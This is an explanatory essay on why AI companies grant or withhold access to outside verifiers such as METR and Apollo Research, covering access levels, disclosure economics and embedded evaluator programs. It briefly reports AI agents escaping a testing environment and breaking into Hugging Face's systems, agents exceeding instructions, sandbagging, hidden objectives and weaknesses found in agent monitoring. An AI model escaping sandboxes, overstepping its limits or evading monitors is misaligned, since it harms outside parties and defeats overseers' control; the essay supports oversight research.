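# Why AI Firms Grant or Withhold Access to Outside Verifiers

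## What do outside verifiers ask to see, and what do AI firms show them?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They publish test results and describe the precautions they take, but outsiders mostly have to trust them. An outside verifier is a person or organization independent of the company that checks these claims or the company's conduct. What a verifier can find out depends on its access, meaning what the company lets it see, query, copy or enter. This can include models, documents, logs, staff and premises.

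No general law requires AI companies to let outsiders examine them in depth, so most deep access depends on the company's consent. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers grant more access, they typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Some of the paper's authors work for organizations that carry out such assessments and stand to gain from more of them, so the paper's recommendations deserve a little caution. Its description of current practice is harder to dispute, because the contract terms that have become public support it.

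### Who the verifiers are

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Donors pay for nearly all of its work, and it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model time that they supply. Apollo Research specializes in testing whether models deceive the people who build and use them, and Transluce builds tools for studying how models behave and what happens inside them.

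Commercial firms now work as evaluators too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the consulting firm Accenture among the company's evaluators, along with METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats. Governments also have their own testers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organization inside the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models by agreement with their developers. The public and private groups are not entirely separate, since UK AISI helps fund METR, and METR has a contract to advise the European Union's AI Office.

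An international inspectorate would be another kind of verifier, but it is still hypothetical. Governments would probably want one to check compliance if they signed a treaty limiting AI development.

The evidence verifiers need depends on what they are checking. To find out whether a model can help someone plan a cyberattack, a verifier needs the model, some skill in prompting it, and time. To judge a safety claim, such as a company's assertion that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving AI agent, the verifier also needs to know how the monitoring works and how often it has failed. To check a company's pledge not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computing power, the verifier needs to examine the chips and the records of what they ran, since talking to the company's existing models would reveal almost nothing about whether it kept the pledge.

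### From a chat window to the server hall

The most limited form of access is black-box access, in which a verifier sends questions to a finished model and reads its answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which UK AISI lists among its research, applied a statistical method for analyzing test scores to 192 language models. It found that a model's answers alone can expose naive sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, and can show that someone has changed the model behind an interface. Time is often a tighter constraint than depth of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

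A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and separate filters block others. Tests of the public version therefore reveal little about what the model could do for someone who got past those defenses. So verifiers ask firms to remove the filters or provide a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. Google let the outside groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024 turn its safety filters down or off.

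Verifiers also ask to see the raw chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. A verifier who reads it can often tell whether a model failed a task or declined to try. All four companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* let METR read the raw chains of thought of the models they shared.

Access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, goes deeper still. With the weights, or the intermediate values the model computes as it runs, a verifier can look for things that never surface in conversation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an experiment in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. The team with the weights and training data found it, and the team that could only send queries did not. This access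 also carries the largest risk of theft, which Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing with an interface that exposes the internals while the weights stay on the company's servers. Checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, can show roughly when a worrying ability appeared, and they are less sensitive than they sound if the verifier only queries them.

Some evidence comes from outside the model. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the public and private versions of the report and other internal data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models had been low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review was part of one of the embedded evaluations of autumn 2026, in which verifiers' staff work inside a company for weeks or months.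 During the evaluation, METR's team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

On-site work can also be much shorter. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices, but they could not query the main model involved in the breach.

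At the far end is the data center, where a treaty inspector might want to count chips or establish what they had been computing.

### Measuring the depth of access

The OpenAI investigation is a good reason not to rank access on a single scale, because a verifier can have extensive access to a company in one respect and none in another. Charnock and colleagues address this by separating model access, information about the model, and the time available. They combine the first two into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which are roughly as follows.

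| Level | What the verifier can do with the model | What the company tells the verifier | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it and read the output; possibly see raw reasoning or switch off filters | Outlines: topics excluded from training, the standing instructions given to the model, a list of safeguards | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Also see the probabilities behind each word, observe some internal values, and retrain the model on chosen data | Methods and sample sizes of the company's own tests; error rates of its safety filters | A release with a significant jump in ability |
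| AL3 | Inspect and alter all internal values, and retrain the model toward an objective of the verifier's choosing | Full internal test reports and transcripts; a detailed breakdown of the training data | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Access to a company's internal information matters more than the usual emphasis on model access suggests. A verifier may find that a model fails at a dangerous task when the company has already got the same model to succeed with better prompting. The verifier cannot know this without the company's internal results. A simple remedy is for the company to give a yes-or-no attestation, as OpenAI once did when it confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its own. This is better than nothing, but the verifier still has to take the company's word for it.

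None of the three levels specifies how much time a verifier gets, but time limits what a verifier can do at each one. In about a week, testers can run the tests they already have, but they usually can't design new ones or repeat the ones that broke. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, several times what the testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got.

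Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale, which grades how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions. At the lower of their four AI Assurance Levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the top level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best practice of January 2026 at the lowest level and consider the upper two not yet feasible, so by their account no AI audit at that time could rule out that a determined company had misled its auditors.

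Goyal and colleagues ran simulated audits and found that the value of deeper access to a model depends on the question being asked. To estimate whether a model treats two groups differently, auditors gained more from extra queries and computing power than from seeing inside it. Deeper access was decisive for catching a developer who reported a false answer to a query. For detecting lies by language models, the first level of access to the model's internals brought most of the improvement, and further levels added little. Two of the three experiments used small models that the researchers had trained themselves, so the results may not apply to frontier systems. Still, they suggest that a company unwilling to expose a model's internals could sometimes offer more queries or computing power instead, though for some questions this would be a poor substitute.

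### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's May 2026 report shows how these terms fit together in a real engagement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in what METR called a pilot. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents that companies use internally could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The assessment window ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026.

Earlier evaluations usually covered one model just before its release, but this one covered each company as a whole at a given moment, whether or not it had anything to launch. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before the public hears of it, and a check tied to releases would miss that period.

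Each participant gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was. The model access would count as black-box on Charnock and colleagues' scale, which includes chains of thought in that category. The information went well beyond what usually comes with such access.

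METR then wrote a private report for each company. The company reviewed it and approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR left the rest out of the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but as a courtesy METR sent them a near-final draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. Some earlier arrangements had required METR to submit its reports for approval, so this one gave it more editorial independence, meaning the right to reach and publish its own conclusions.

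The companies still kept a good deal of control. Any of them could have withdrawn for any reason before approving the release of its non-public information, and METR would not have disclosed the withdrawal. Companies could also redact or anonymize facts about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

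METR acknowledged that it let companies withdraw silently and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions partly because it depends on good working relationships with them. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in the terms gives a reason to think them false. But readers can't know whether a fifth company began the process and left.

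METR's ordinary confidentiality rules make that kind of silence hard to interpret. METR (2026) warns staff against confirming that they lack access to something, because if they deny having access in some cases, declining to answer in others implies that they have it. Staff also refer to unreleased models by animal codenames. These rules are sensible for an organization that handles several rivals' secrets, but they also mean that METR usually won't mention it when a company refuses access.

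By November the terms had shifted somewhat. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. A company can let a verifier see evidence without letting it publish that evidence.

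### What consent leaves in the company's hands

When access is voluntary, the company chooses who gets it. Anthropic has published reasonable criteria for its evaluators, but it also decides who meets them. The criteria are that evaluators should have expertise in testing frontier models and should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

The company also has a lot of influence over what the verifier examines. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to analyze only the events of July 7 to 13 (Fortune, 2026). Many of the key events fell within those dates, but OpenAI's own report also covered the periods before and after. The two sides agreed on seven questions in advance, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the answers. But it let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work, which is largely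 why outsiders can judge how narrow the inquiry was.

The company may also set the terms of publication. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, OpenAI wrote that it had the final say over what goes into its system cards, which describe new models and their testing. The company also decides when access ends and whether to grant it again, so a verifier who wants future access has a reason to be agreeable, even if no one mentions it.

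Compelled access would change only some of this. American companies that sell shares to the public must file audited accounts every year. They choose and pay their auditor, much as an AI company chooses its evaluator, but they can't skip the audit in a bad year, and they must announce it if they drop their auditor.

Apart from the European Union's rules on external evaluation, AI companies' legal duties tend to concern reporting, which is a much weaker check because the company writes the report. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents." Goyal and colleagues point out that the definition is narrow, covering death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation. The break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger the reporting requirement, and outsiders investigated it because OpenAI asked them to.

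## What does economic theory say about when a firm opens itself to inspection?

Since about 1980, economists have studied why a firm would voluntarily disclose information about itself, as OpenAI did after the breach. Their models mostly concern a seller who knows more than a buyer about a product's quality, or a manager who knows more than investors about the firm. These models apply fairly well to an AI company that knows more than outsiders about how safe its systems are, though some of their assumptions fit badly.

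### Why silence should look bad

A seller who can't lie about quality does best to disclose it, a result economists call unraveling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains it with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, but only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but can't lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, even as a monopolist.

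Suppose that AI firms differ in safety quality, which is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own quality, a verifier can establish it for free, and outsiders reward a firm according to the quality they believe it has. At first no firm grants access, so outsiders credit every firm with the average, 50. Any firm above 50 does better by opening up. The average among the remaining firms is then 25, so those between 25 and 50 open up too. The average falls to 12.5, and so on, until only a firm with a quality of zero has nothing to gain by opening up.

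Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, works through the same rounds using students' grades and gives a short proof. Outsiders assume each silent firm is of average quality for the silent group. If the silent firms differ in quality, the best of them is above that average, so it always prefers to open up.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but can't falsify them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and presumes that whatever the salesman holds back is very bad, so the salesman reveals everything.

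If this theory described the AI industry, a law against lying would be enough and compulsory inspection would add little, because companies would already be competing to show verifiers everything. They plainly aren't, so at least one of the theory's assumptions must be wrong.

### When access costs something

A company that grants access needs staff to prepare documents and answer questions. It also bears a disclosure cost, which is whatever it loses when information about it reaches rivals, regulators or courts. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, surveys the models that followed the unraveling result, including his own 1983 model, in which disclosure has a fixed cost. With such a cost, some firms stay silent even though outsiders know that silence is a bad sign.

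To see why, let w be the reward for each point of quality that outsiders believe a firm has. The reward might come as sales, a higher share price or the goodwill of officials. Let c be the cost of granting access. A firm that opens up receives wq − c. If every firm below some threshold x stays closed, outsiders credit the closed firms with their average quality, x/2, and each receives wx/2. The firm exactly at the threshold is indifferent, so:

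wx − c = wx/2, which gives x = 2c/w.

If w is 1 and c is 10, firms above 20 open to inspection, and outsiders rate the closed ones at 10. A firm at 15 would be left with 5 after paying the access cost c, so it stays closed and accepts being underrated at 10.

| Cost of access (c) | Firms that open up when w = 1 | Firms that open up when w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Those above 20 | Those above 40 |
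| 20 | Those above 40 | Those above 80 |
| 30 | Those above 60 | None |
| 50 or more | None | None |

When w is 1, the threshold rises by two points for every extra point of cost. Each firm that closes is better than the firms already closed, so it raises their average and makes silence less damaging for the next firm. Halving w doubles the threshold, and a firm has only limited control over w. If customers or officials lost interest in safety, w would fall and some firms would have reason to close, even though their models and costs had not changed.

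Firms as a group lose when some of them open up. Outsiders' average belief stays at 50 whoever opens up, so access only shifts reward from worse firms to better ones, and the firms that open bear the cost of doing so. At a cost of 30, two firms in five open up, and the average firm ends up with 38 instead of the 50 it would have had if none did. Smith points out that a firm would therefore rather commit in advance never to disclose. The public may well prefer disclosure, since it could use the information to avoid a dangerous product, a benefit that the example leaves out. But AI companies might collectively prefer a norm of modest access, even when the safest of them would gain by granting more. Verrecchia notes that firms may also be tempted to avoid acquiring the information at all, which for an AI company would mean not running the tests.

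Treating the cost of disclosure as fixed is a simplification. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news about a firm can attract rivals into its market, so the best firms may keep quiet while middling ones disclose. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) considers a setting in which disclosure costs a firm more when outsiders know less about it. In that setting, the companies a verifier could learn most about would also face the highest cost of granting access. Costs can also fall as secrets age, which gives firms a reason to delay disclosure rather than refuse it. By this reasoning, an AI company should be more willing to let verifiers inspect a two-year-old model than one it is about to release.

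### When a firm may have nothing to show

The cost of disclosure doesn't explain every case in which a firm withholds information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts when releasing them would move the share price but not affect the firm's future earnings. One answer is that some managers have no information and can't prove it, so investors can't tell them apart from managers who are hiding bad news.

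Suppose there are 100 firms, w is 1, disclosure is free, and 25 of the firms don't know their own quality, q. The threshold is then about 33. The 25 informed firms below it stay silent, and their average quality is about 17. The 25 uninformed firms average 50. Outsiders can't tell the two groups apart, so they credit every silent firm with the combined average of about 33, which is what a firm at the threshold would get by disclosing. If half of all firms were uninformed, the threshold would rise to about 41.

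It can never reach 50, however many firms are uninformed, because the informed firms that stay silent pull the group's average below 50. A high cost of opening up, by contrast, can keep even excellent firms closed. So if a safer-than-average AI company refuses access, outsiders' doubt about what it knows can't fully explain the refusal.

Bad news from elsewhere can lead a silent firm to disclose. If an accident makes outsiders lower their estimate of the firm's quality from 33 to 15, the firm now gains by disclosing if its true quality is 25, although this reveals that it had evidence all along. Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, treats this pattern as a way to identify managers who had been withholding information. OpenAI's invitation to investigators after the breach fits the pattern loosely, but a company might also call in outsiders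 after an accident to find out what happened.

A firm that doesn't know how safe its model is can't publish the answer, but it can let a verifier find out, so ignorance is a weaker excuse for refusing access than for publishing nothing. Suppose again that a quarter of firms are uninformed and that access costs 10. If the uninformed firms all stayed closed, informed firms would open up only above a threshold of about 44, and outsiders would assume a closed firm's quality was 34 on average. But an uninformed firm can expect an inspection to find a quality of 50, which leaves it with 40 after the cost of access. That is more than 34, so it opens up. Once the uninformed firms have opened up, the threshold for the rest drops back to 20. This assumes that an uninformed firm doesn't mind the risk of a bad result, and a firm that suspects something is badly wrong might mind it a great deal.

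### Continuing and withdrawing

A company that already grants access has to decide, with each new model, whether to go on. Let s be the quality with which outsiders credit a closed firm, so that the benefit of staying open is w(q − s). Let P be the penalty for being seen to withdraw, over and above what any closed firm suffers. The company continues as long as:

w(q − s) − c ≥ −P.

In other words, it will put up with a loss on access if the loss is no larger than the penalty for leaving.

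If w is 1 and s is 10, a firm with a quality of 50 has a benefit of 40, so at a cost of 10 it gains 30 by staying open. If the cost rises to 45, perhaps because the new model contains more valuable secrets, the firm loses 5 from access and stays open only if the penalty is at least 5. If the cost stays at 10 but w falls to 0.2, the benefit shrinks to 8 and the firm loses 2 from access.

A penalty fixed at 5, such as a contractual payment, would keep the firm from leaving in either case. A reputational penalty might not, because its size also depends on w. If outsiders lower their rating of a departing firm by five points, the firm loses 5 when w is 1 but only 1 when w is 0.2, so in the second case it leaves. A reputational penalty is therefore weakest when public interest in safety has collapsed, which is when a penalty is most needed to preserve access.

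Withdrawals can also spread. Suppose the cost rises from 10 to 30 for every firm, there is no penalty, and the models have changed so much that old inspections no longer count. Outsiders still credit closed firms with 10, so firms between 20 and 40 withdraw. That raises the closed group's average to 20, which makes staying closed more attractive, so firms between 40 and 50 withdraw too. Withdrawals continue in smaller steps and stop at 60. A penalty of 10 would stop them at 40 if outsiders otherwise treated all closed firms alike.

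A company is penalized for withdrawing only if outsiders notice. METR allowed companies to withdraw silently from its Frontier Risk Report, which presumably made it easier for four rivals to agree to take part but also removed most of the penalty for leaving. A published schedule of inspections would make the penalty larger, because outsiders could see when an inspection was missed. The penalty would also be smaller if the company had an innocent explanation, such as a new security rule, unless its rivals continued under the same rule. And if outsiders assume that a new model is as safe as the last one a verifier examined, the company can withdraw and still benefit from that inspection for a while.

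Smith mentions a model by Einhorn and Ziv (2008) in which disclosure is costly and a firm that has information in one period is likely to have it in the next. Firms that disclose in that model tend to keep disclosing, presumably because outsiders would not believe they had nothing to disclose if they stopped. A cautious company might foresee this and never start. More generally, a large penalty for leaving a scheme may deter companies from joining it.

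### How well the assumptions fit AI

Unraveling requires claims that a third party can easily check, such as the weight of a diamond. Grossman's counterexample is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which can't be easily checked because nobody has defined "best". The claim that an AI model is safe is much more like the doctor's claim. Narrower claims, such as that a model failed a fixed list of hacking tasks, are easier to check. We would therefore expect companies to be more open about matters that have agreed tests than about whether they could control their future systems.

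Grossman suggests that when buyers can't check quality, a seller can offer a warranty instead. Buyers may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down, and they will be suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full warranty. An AI company could in principle promise to pay for any harm its models cause. But a catastrophe could cost more than the company owns, and it may only be luck that a model hasn't caused one yet.

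Even when a test exists, the verifier may not get a clear answer. Suppose half of all inspections are inconclusive, and outsiders then credit the firm with the average quality of the firms that opened up. At a cost of 30, with w at 1, the threshold for opening up falls from 60 to 20, because weaker firms now have an even chance of being credited with that average. Twice as many firms grant access, but outsiders still learn the true quality of only 40% of all firms. A rise in the number of firms granting access is therefore poor evidence that outsiders know more.

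False alarms, by contrast, hurt the safest firms most. If outsiders take reports at face value, a 10% chance of a wrongful score of zero lowers the expected score of a firm that deserves an 80 by eight points, but that of a firm that deserves a 30 by only three.

Milgrom's result also depends on the buyer being able to tell when the salesman is holding something back. Readers of AI evaluations often can't, since METR, for example, doesn't report every refusal or redaction. When the buyer can take in only a few results, Milgrom finds that the salesman shows the best ones. If a company has ten test results and shows the best three, readers can infer that the other seven were no better than the worst of those three, but not how bad they were.

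The weakest assumption is probably that outsiders think less of a firm that stays closed. Most chatbot users probably don't know whether an outside verifier has examined the product, or on what terms. Suppose half of outsiders infer nothing from a firm staying closed and credit every closed firm with 50. At a cost of 10, the threshold rises from 20 to about 47, even though access is cheap and the verifier makes no mistakes. A few skeptical buyers could still have a large effect if they spend enough.

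Firms also sometimes disclose more than the standard models predict. Smith cites Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020), who found that these models can't explain how often managers volunteer bad news about their firms. Managers may want a reputation for candor or fear a lawsuit if the news comes out later, and an AI company may also hope to head off regulation. In the simple models, a manager cares only about what outsiders believe today, so they leave these motives out.

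### What the verifier stands to gain

Verifiers also have costs, and good testing is expensive. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses game theory to study what would lead auditors of AI companies to invest in it. In the model, the government makes every company use an auditor but can't tell good auditors from bad ones. A good auditor catches unsafe development 60% of the time and loses 1 without a subsidy. A bad auditor catches nothing and breaks even. Companies can see which kind they have before they decide whether to cut corners. In the main example, cutting corners lets them work one and a half times as fast.

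Paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails because companies behave well when a good auditor is watching. The auditor then earns no bounties to cover its investment in good auditing, so it stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. In simulations with 50 auditors and 50 companies, auditors learned not to invest, and larger bounties didn't help.

Bova recommends paying every auditor and taking the money back from any that missed unsafe conduct they should have caught. With a payment of 1.2, a good auditor whose companies behave well nets 0.2, while a bad auditor whose companies cut corners returns the payment and nets nothing. Good auditing is then more profitable, though not every auditor in the simulations invested in it. Much larger payments led more auditors to invest where the risks were low, which slowed companies down for little benefit.

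The scheme works only if someone discovers what the auditors missed, so the government has to monitor incidents closely. That seems feasible for failures that happen regularly, but much less so for a catastrophe that may happen once or never. The benefits also shrank when the simulated market had about ten AI companies instead of 50, and only a handful of companies work at the frontier.

The biggest difference between the model and current practice is that the model's audits are compulsory. When access is voluntary, a company that intends to cut corners can choose a bad auditor or none, and an auditor that catches a company may not be given access again. Any payment for good auditing would also have to compensate auditors for that risk. METR faces the same risk, even though it takes no fees from AI companies.

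## Does opening up earn a firm a reputation for safety?

A real AI company deals with several groups of outsiders, who notice different things and reward or punish it in different ways. The models in the last section represent them as a single group with a single opinion.

### Whose opinion counts

The groups whose opinion of a firm is most likely to matter are customers, recruits, investors, legislators and the general public. There is little direct evidence that any of them treats a firm better for giving outside verifiers access.

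The reward w in the last section depends on what people do. Polls are weak evidence of this, because someone who tells a pollster they worry about AI may keep using the same chatbot. Good evidence would be customers changing suppliers, or recruits turning down jobs, because a company had granted or refused access. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer verifiers different amounts of access, but such an effect would still be hard to detect because their products and prices differ too.

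Large business customers are in the best position to ask for proof of safety before they buy. But Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Accenture was already the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, when Anthropic hired it as an evaluator. So at least one large customer didn't wait for evaluators to start working inside the company before it bought, though it may have run checks of its own.

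Safety researchers pay much closer attention. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the terms of the company's November program for outside assessors unacceptable. AI companies compete to hire people like these, so their opinion probably matters more than that of most groups their size. But people can disapprove of a company and still work there, and these critics had already left.

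Investors' preferences are less clear. They have a reason to want outsiders to look for hidden safety problems, which could lead to lawsuits or lost markets. But they would lose money if a verifier leaked the company's secrets.

Legislators have at least asked verifiers for evidence. On September 15, 2026, the US House science committee met representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face at a briefing on AI loss-of-control incidents, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's president submitted testimony to the Senate two weeks later, and Apollo Research's chief executive has also spoken there. A company that treats verifiers badly therefore risks having them tell lawmakers about it. That may be a strong incentive, but it is hard to separate from the wish to avoid regulation.

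Openness can attract unwelcome public attention. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the reaction to METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The report raised concern in the field about how close the top companies were to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and some people called for new regulation. Anthropic had given METR unusually deep access, and one result was alarming news coverage of the company. In practice, a company may look worse than its rivals simply because a verifier has described its problems and not theirs, whereas in the economic models outsiders would also think less of rivals that had not allowed a similar study.

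### From the break-ins to the September pledges

Outside testing began long before the incidents of 2026. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. OpenAI or Anthropic took part in 12 of them, each on its own models, and 11 of those 12 came out before the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. The other three covered Chinese models, which METR tested without their developers' involvement.

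Some of the deeper access also came first. METR's *Updates* include an exercise, published in March 2026, in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR was collecting evidence from four companies for its Frontier Risk Report at about the same time.

During the summer, AI agents from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, got into real outside systems. OpenAI and Anthropic let METR investigate. Сизов (2026) reports in the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that from late August, a new case of agents exceeding their instructions came to light every week or two.

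The break-ins also made the usual tests of finished models look inadequate. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. When Apollo published this, it was trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to benefit from the conclusion. The argument is still sound, and METR had already looked beyond model releases in its Frontier Risk Report for a similar reason.

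On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would see roughly what the company's own researchers see. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same kind of access that day.

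Some of the work Amodei pledged was already under way when he announced it, since METR says its high-access assessment of Anthropic ran from August to October. OpenAI had more left to do.

### What the two companies delivered

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, about five weeks after the pledge. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, subject to some redactions.

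On November 16, about nine weeks later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. OpenAI's programs are much more specific than Anthropic's.

| Company and verifier | People and duration | What the verifier examines |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Six people, with a pledge of ongoing access | Models, safety practices and the management of risk |
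| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | A team of interpretability researchers | The internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |
| OpenAI: METR | Two planned assessments | Misbehavior in one very large training run; the monitoring of AI agents |
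| OpenAI: Transluce | OpenAI-approved staff for six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior |

Within these limits, some verifiers get access to material that an outsider testing a finished model would see very little of. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes what each verifier will do. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning is a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. METR can sample checkpoints from the run and read records of what the model did, and it sets its own priorities for that work. For the first stage of its work, Apollo gets unreleased models, relevant training data and the behavior that OpenAI's monitors flagged.

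Critics say Altman promised something else. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four groups really seemed able to talk to employees. None of the groups could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. This is a serious restriction because an employee with something awkward to report may well not be approved.

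OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request written confirmation of what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors had deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging key safety claims.

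OpenAI has a fair case that the program improves on what came before, but it doesn't answer the charge about Altman's promise. Transluce, one of the company's own partners, concedes this in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but notes that the company presented it as fulfilling an accord it had signed at the White House and didn't mention Altman's promise. He suspects that OpenAI is retreating from the promise and hopes the program will turn out to be a step toward keeping it.

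Anthropic came much closer to keeping its promise, but Gyges doubts that even keeping it fully would achieve much. Six people are few for a company of Anthropic's size, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. METR's staff are like those examiners in where they sit and what they can see, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

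### What would make the signal believable

If a careless company could make the same promise just as easily, outsiders would learn nothing from it. Access is good evidence of safety only if granting it burdens a careless company more than a careful one. The chance of an embarrassing finding can create that difference.

Suppose any company that grants access loses 10 units of value in staff time and exposed secrets, and another 50 if verifiers make a serious finding. The chance of such a finding is 10% at a careful company and 60% at a careless one, so the careful company loses 15 on average and the careless one 40. If opening up earns a reputation worth 30, only the careful company will do it. But suppose companies can narrow the verifiers' scope, which lowers the chances to 5% and 20%. The average losses fall to 12.5 and 20, so both companies gain by opening up, and outsiders can no longer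 tell them apart by whether they grant access.

This is why the critics were right to care about Slack and approved lists, and why a large budget is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in their arrangement over five years, but a careless company with the same money could do that too.

Anthropic has risked embarrassment by opening up. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automating AI research in the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The company was expected to revise the public version. The November reviews were also uncomfortable. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report, which METR was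 able to read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not false, but only someone with the private report could have seen how close the estimate was to two.

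OpenAI has taken some risk as well. In October METR published the results of another three-week exercise, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. The November program had just begun by early December, so it is too early to say whether it will produce findings unwelcome to the company.

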